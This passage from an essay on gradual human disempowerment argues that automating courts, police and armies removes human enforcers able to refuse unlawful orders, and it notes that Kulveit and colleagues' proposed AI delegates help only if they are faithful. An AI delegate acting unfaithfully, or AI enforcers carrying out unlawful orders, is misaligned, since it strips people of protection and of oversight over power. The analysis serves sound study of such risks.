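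The same argument applies to courts, police and armies, where keeping people could be a much greater disadvantage if rival countries automated theirs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using AI delegates to represent people's interests at the speed of AI-run institutions, but that works only if the delegates are faithful. Human judges and soldiers can also be unjust, but reserved land, public shares and yearly payments are only promises unless somebody enforces them. A government that wants to break those promises needs the enforcers' cooperation as long as they are people who can refuse an unlawful order.
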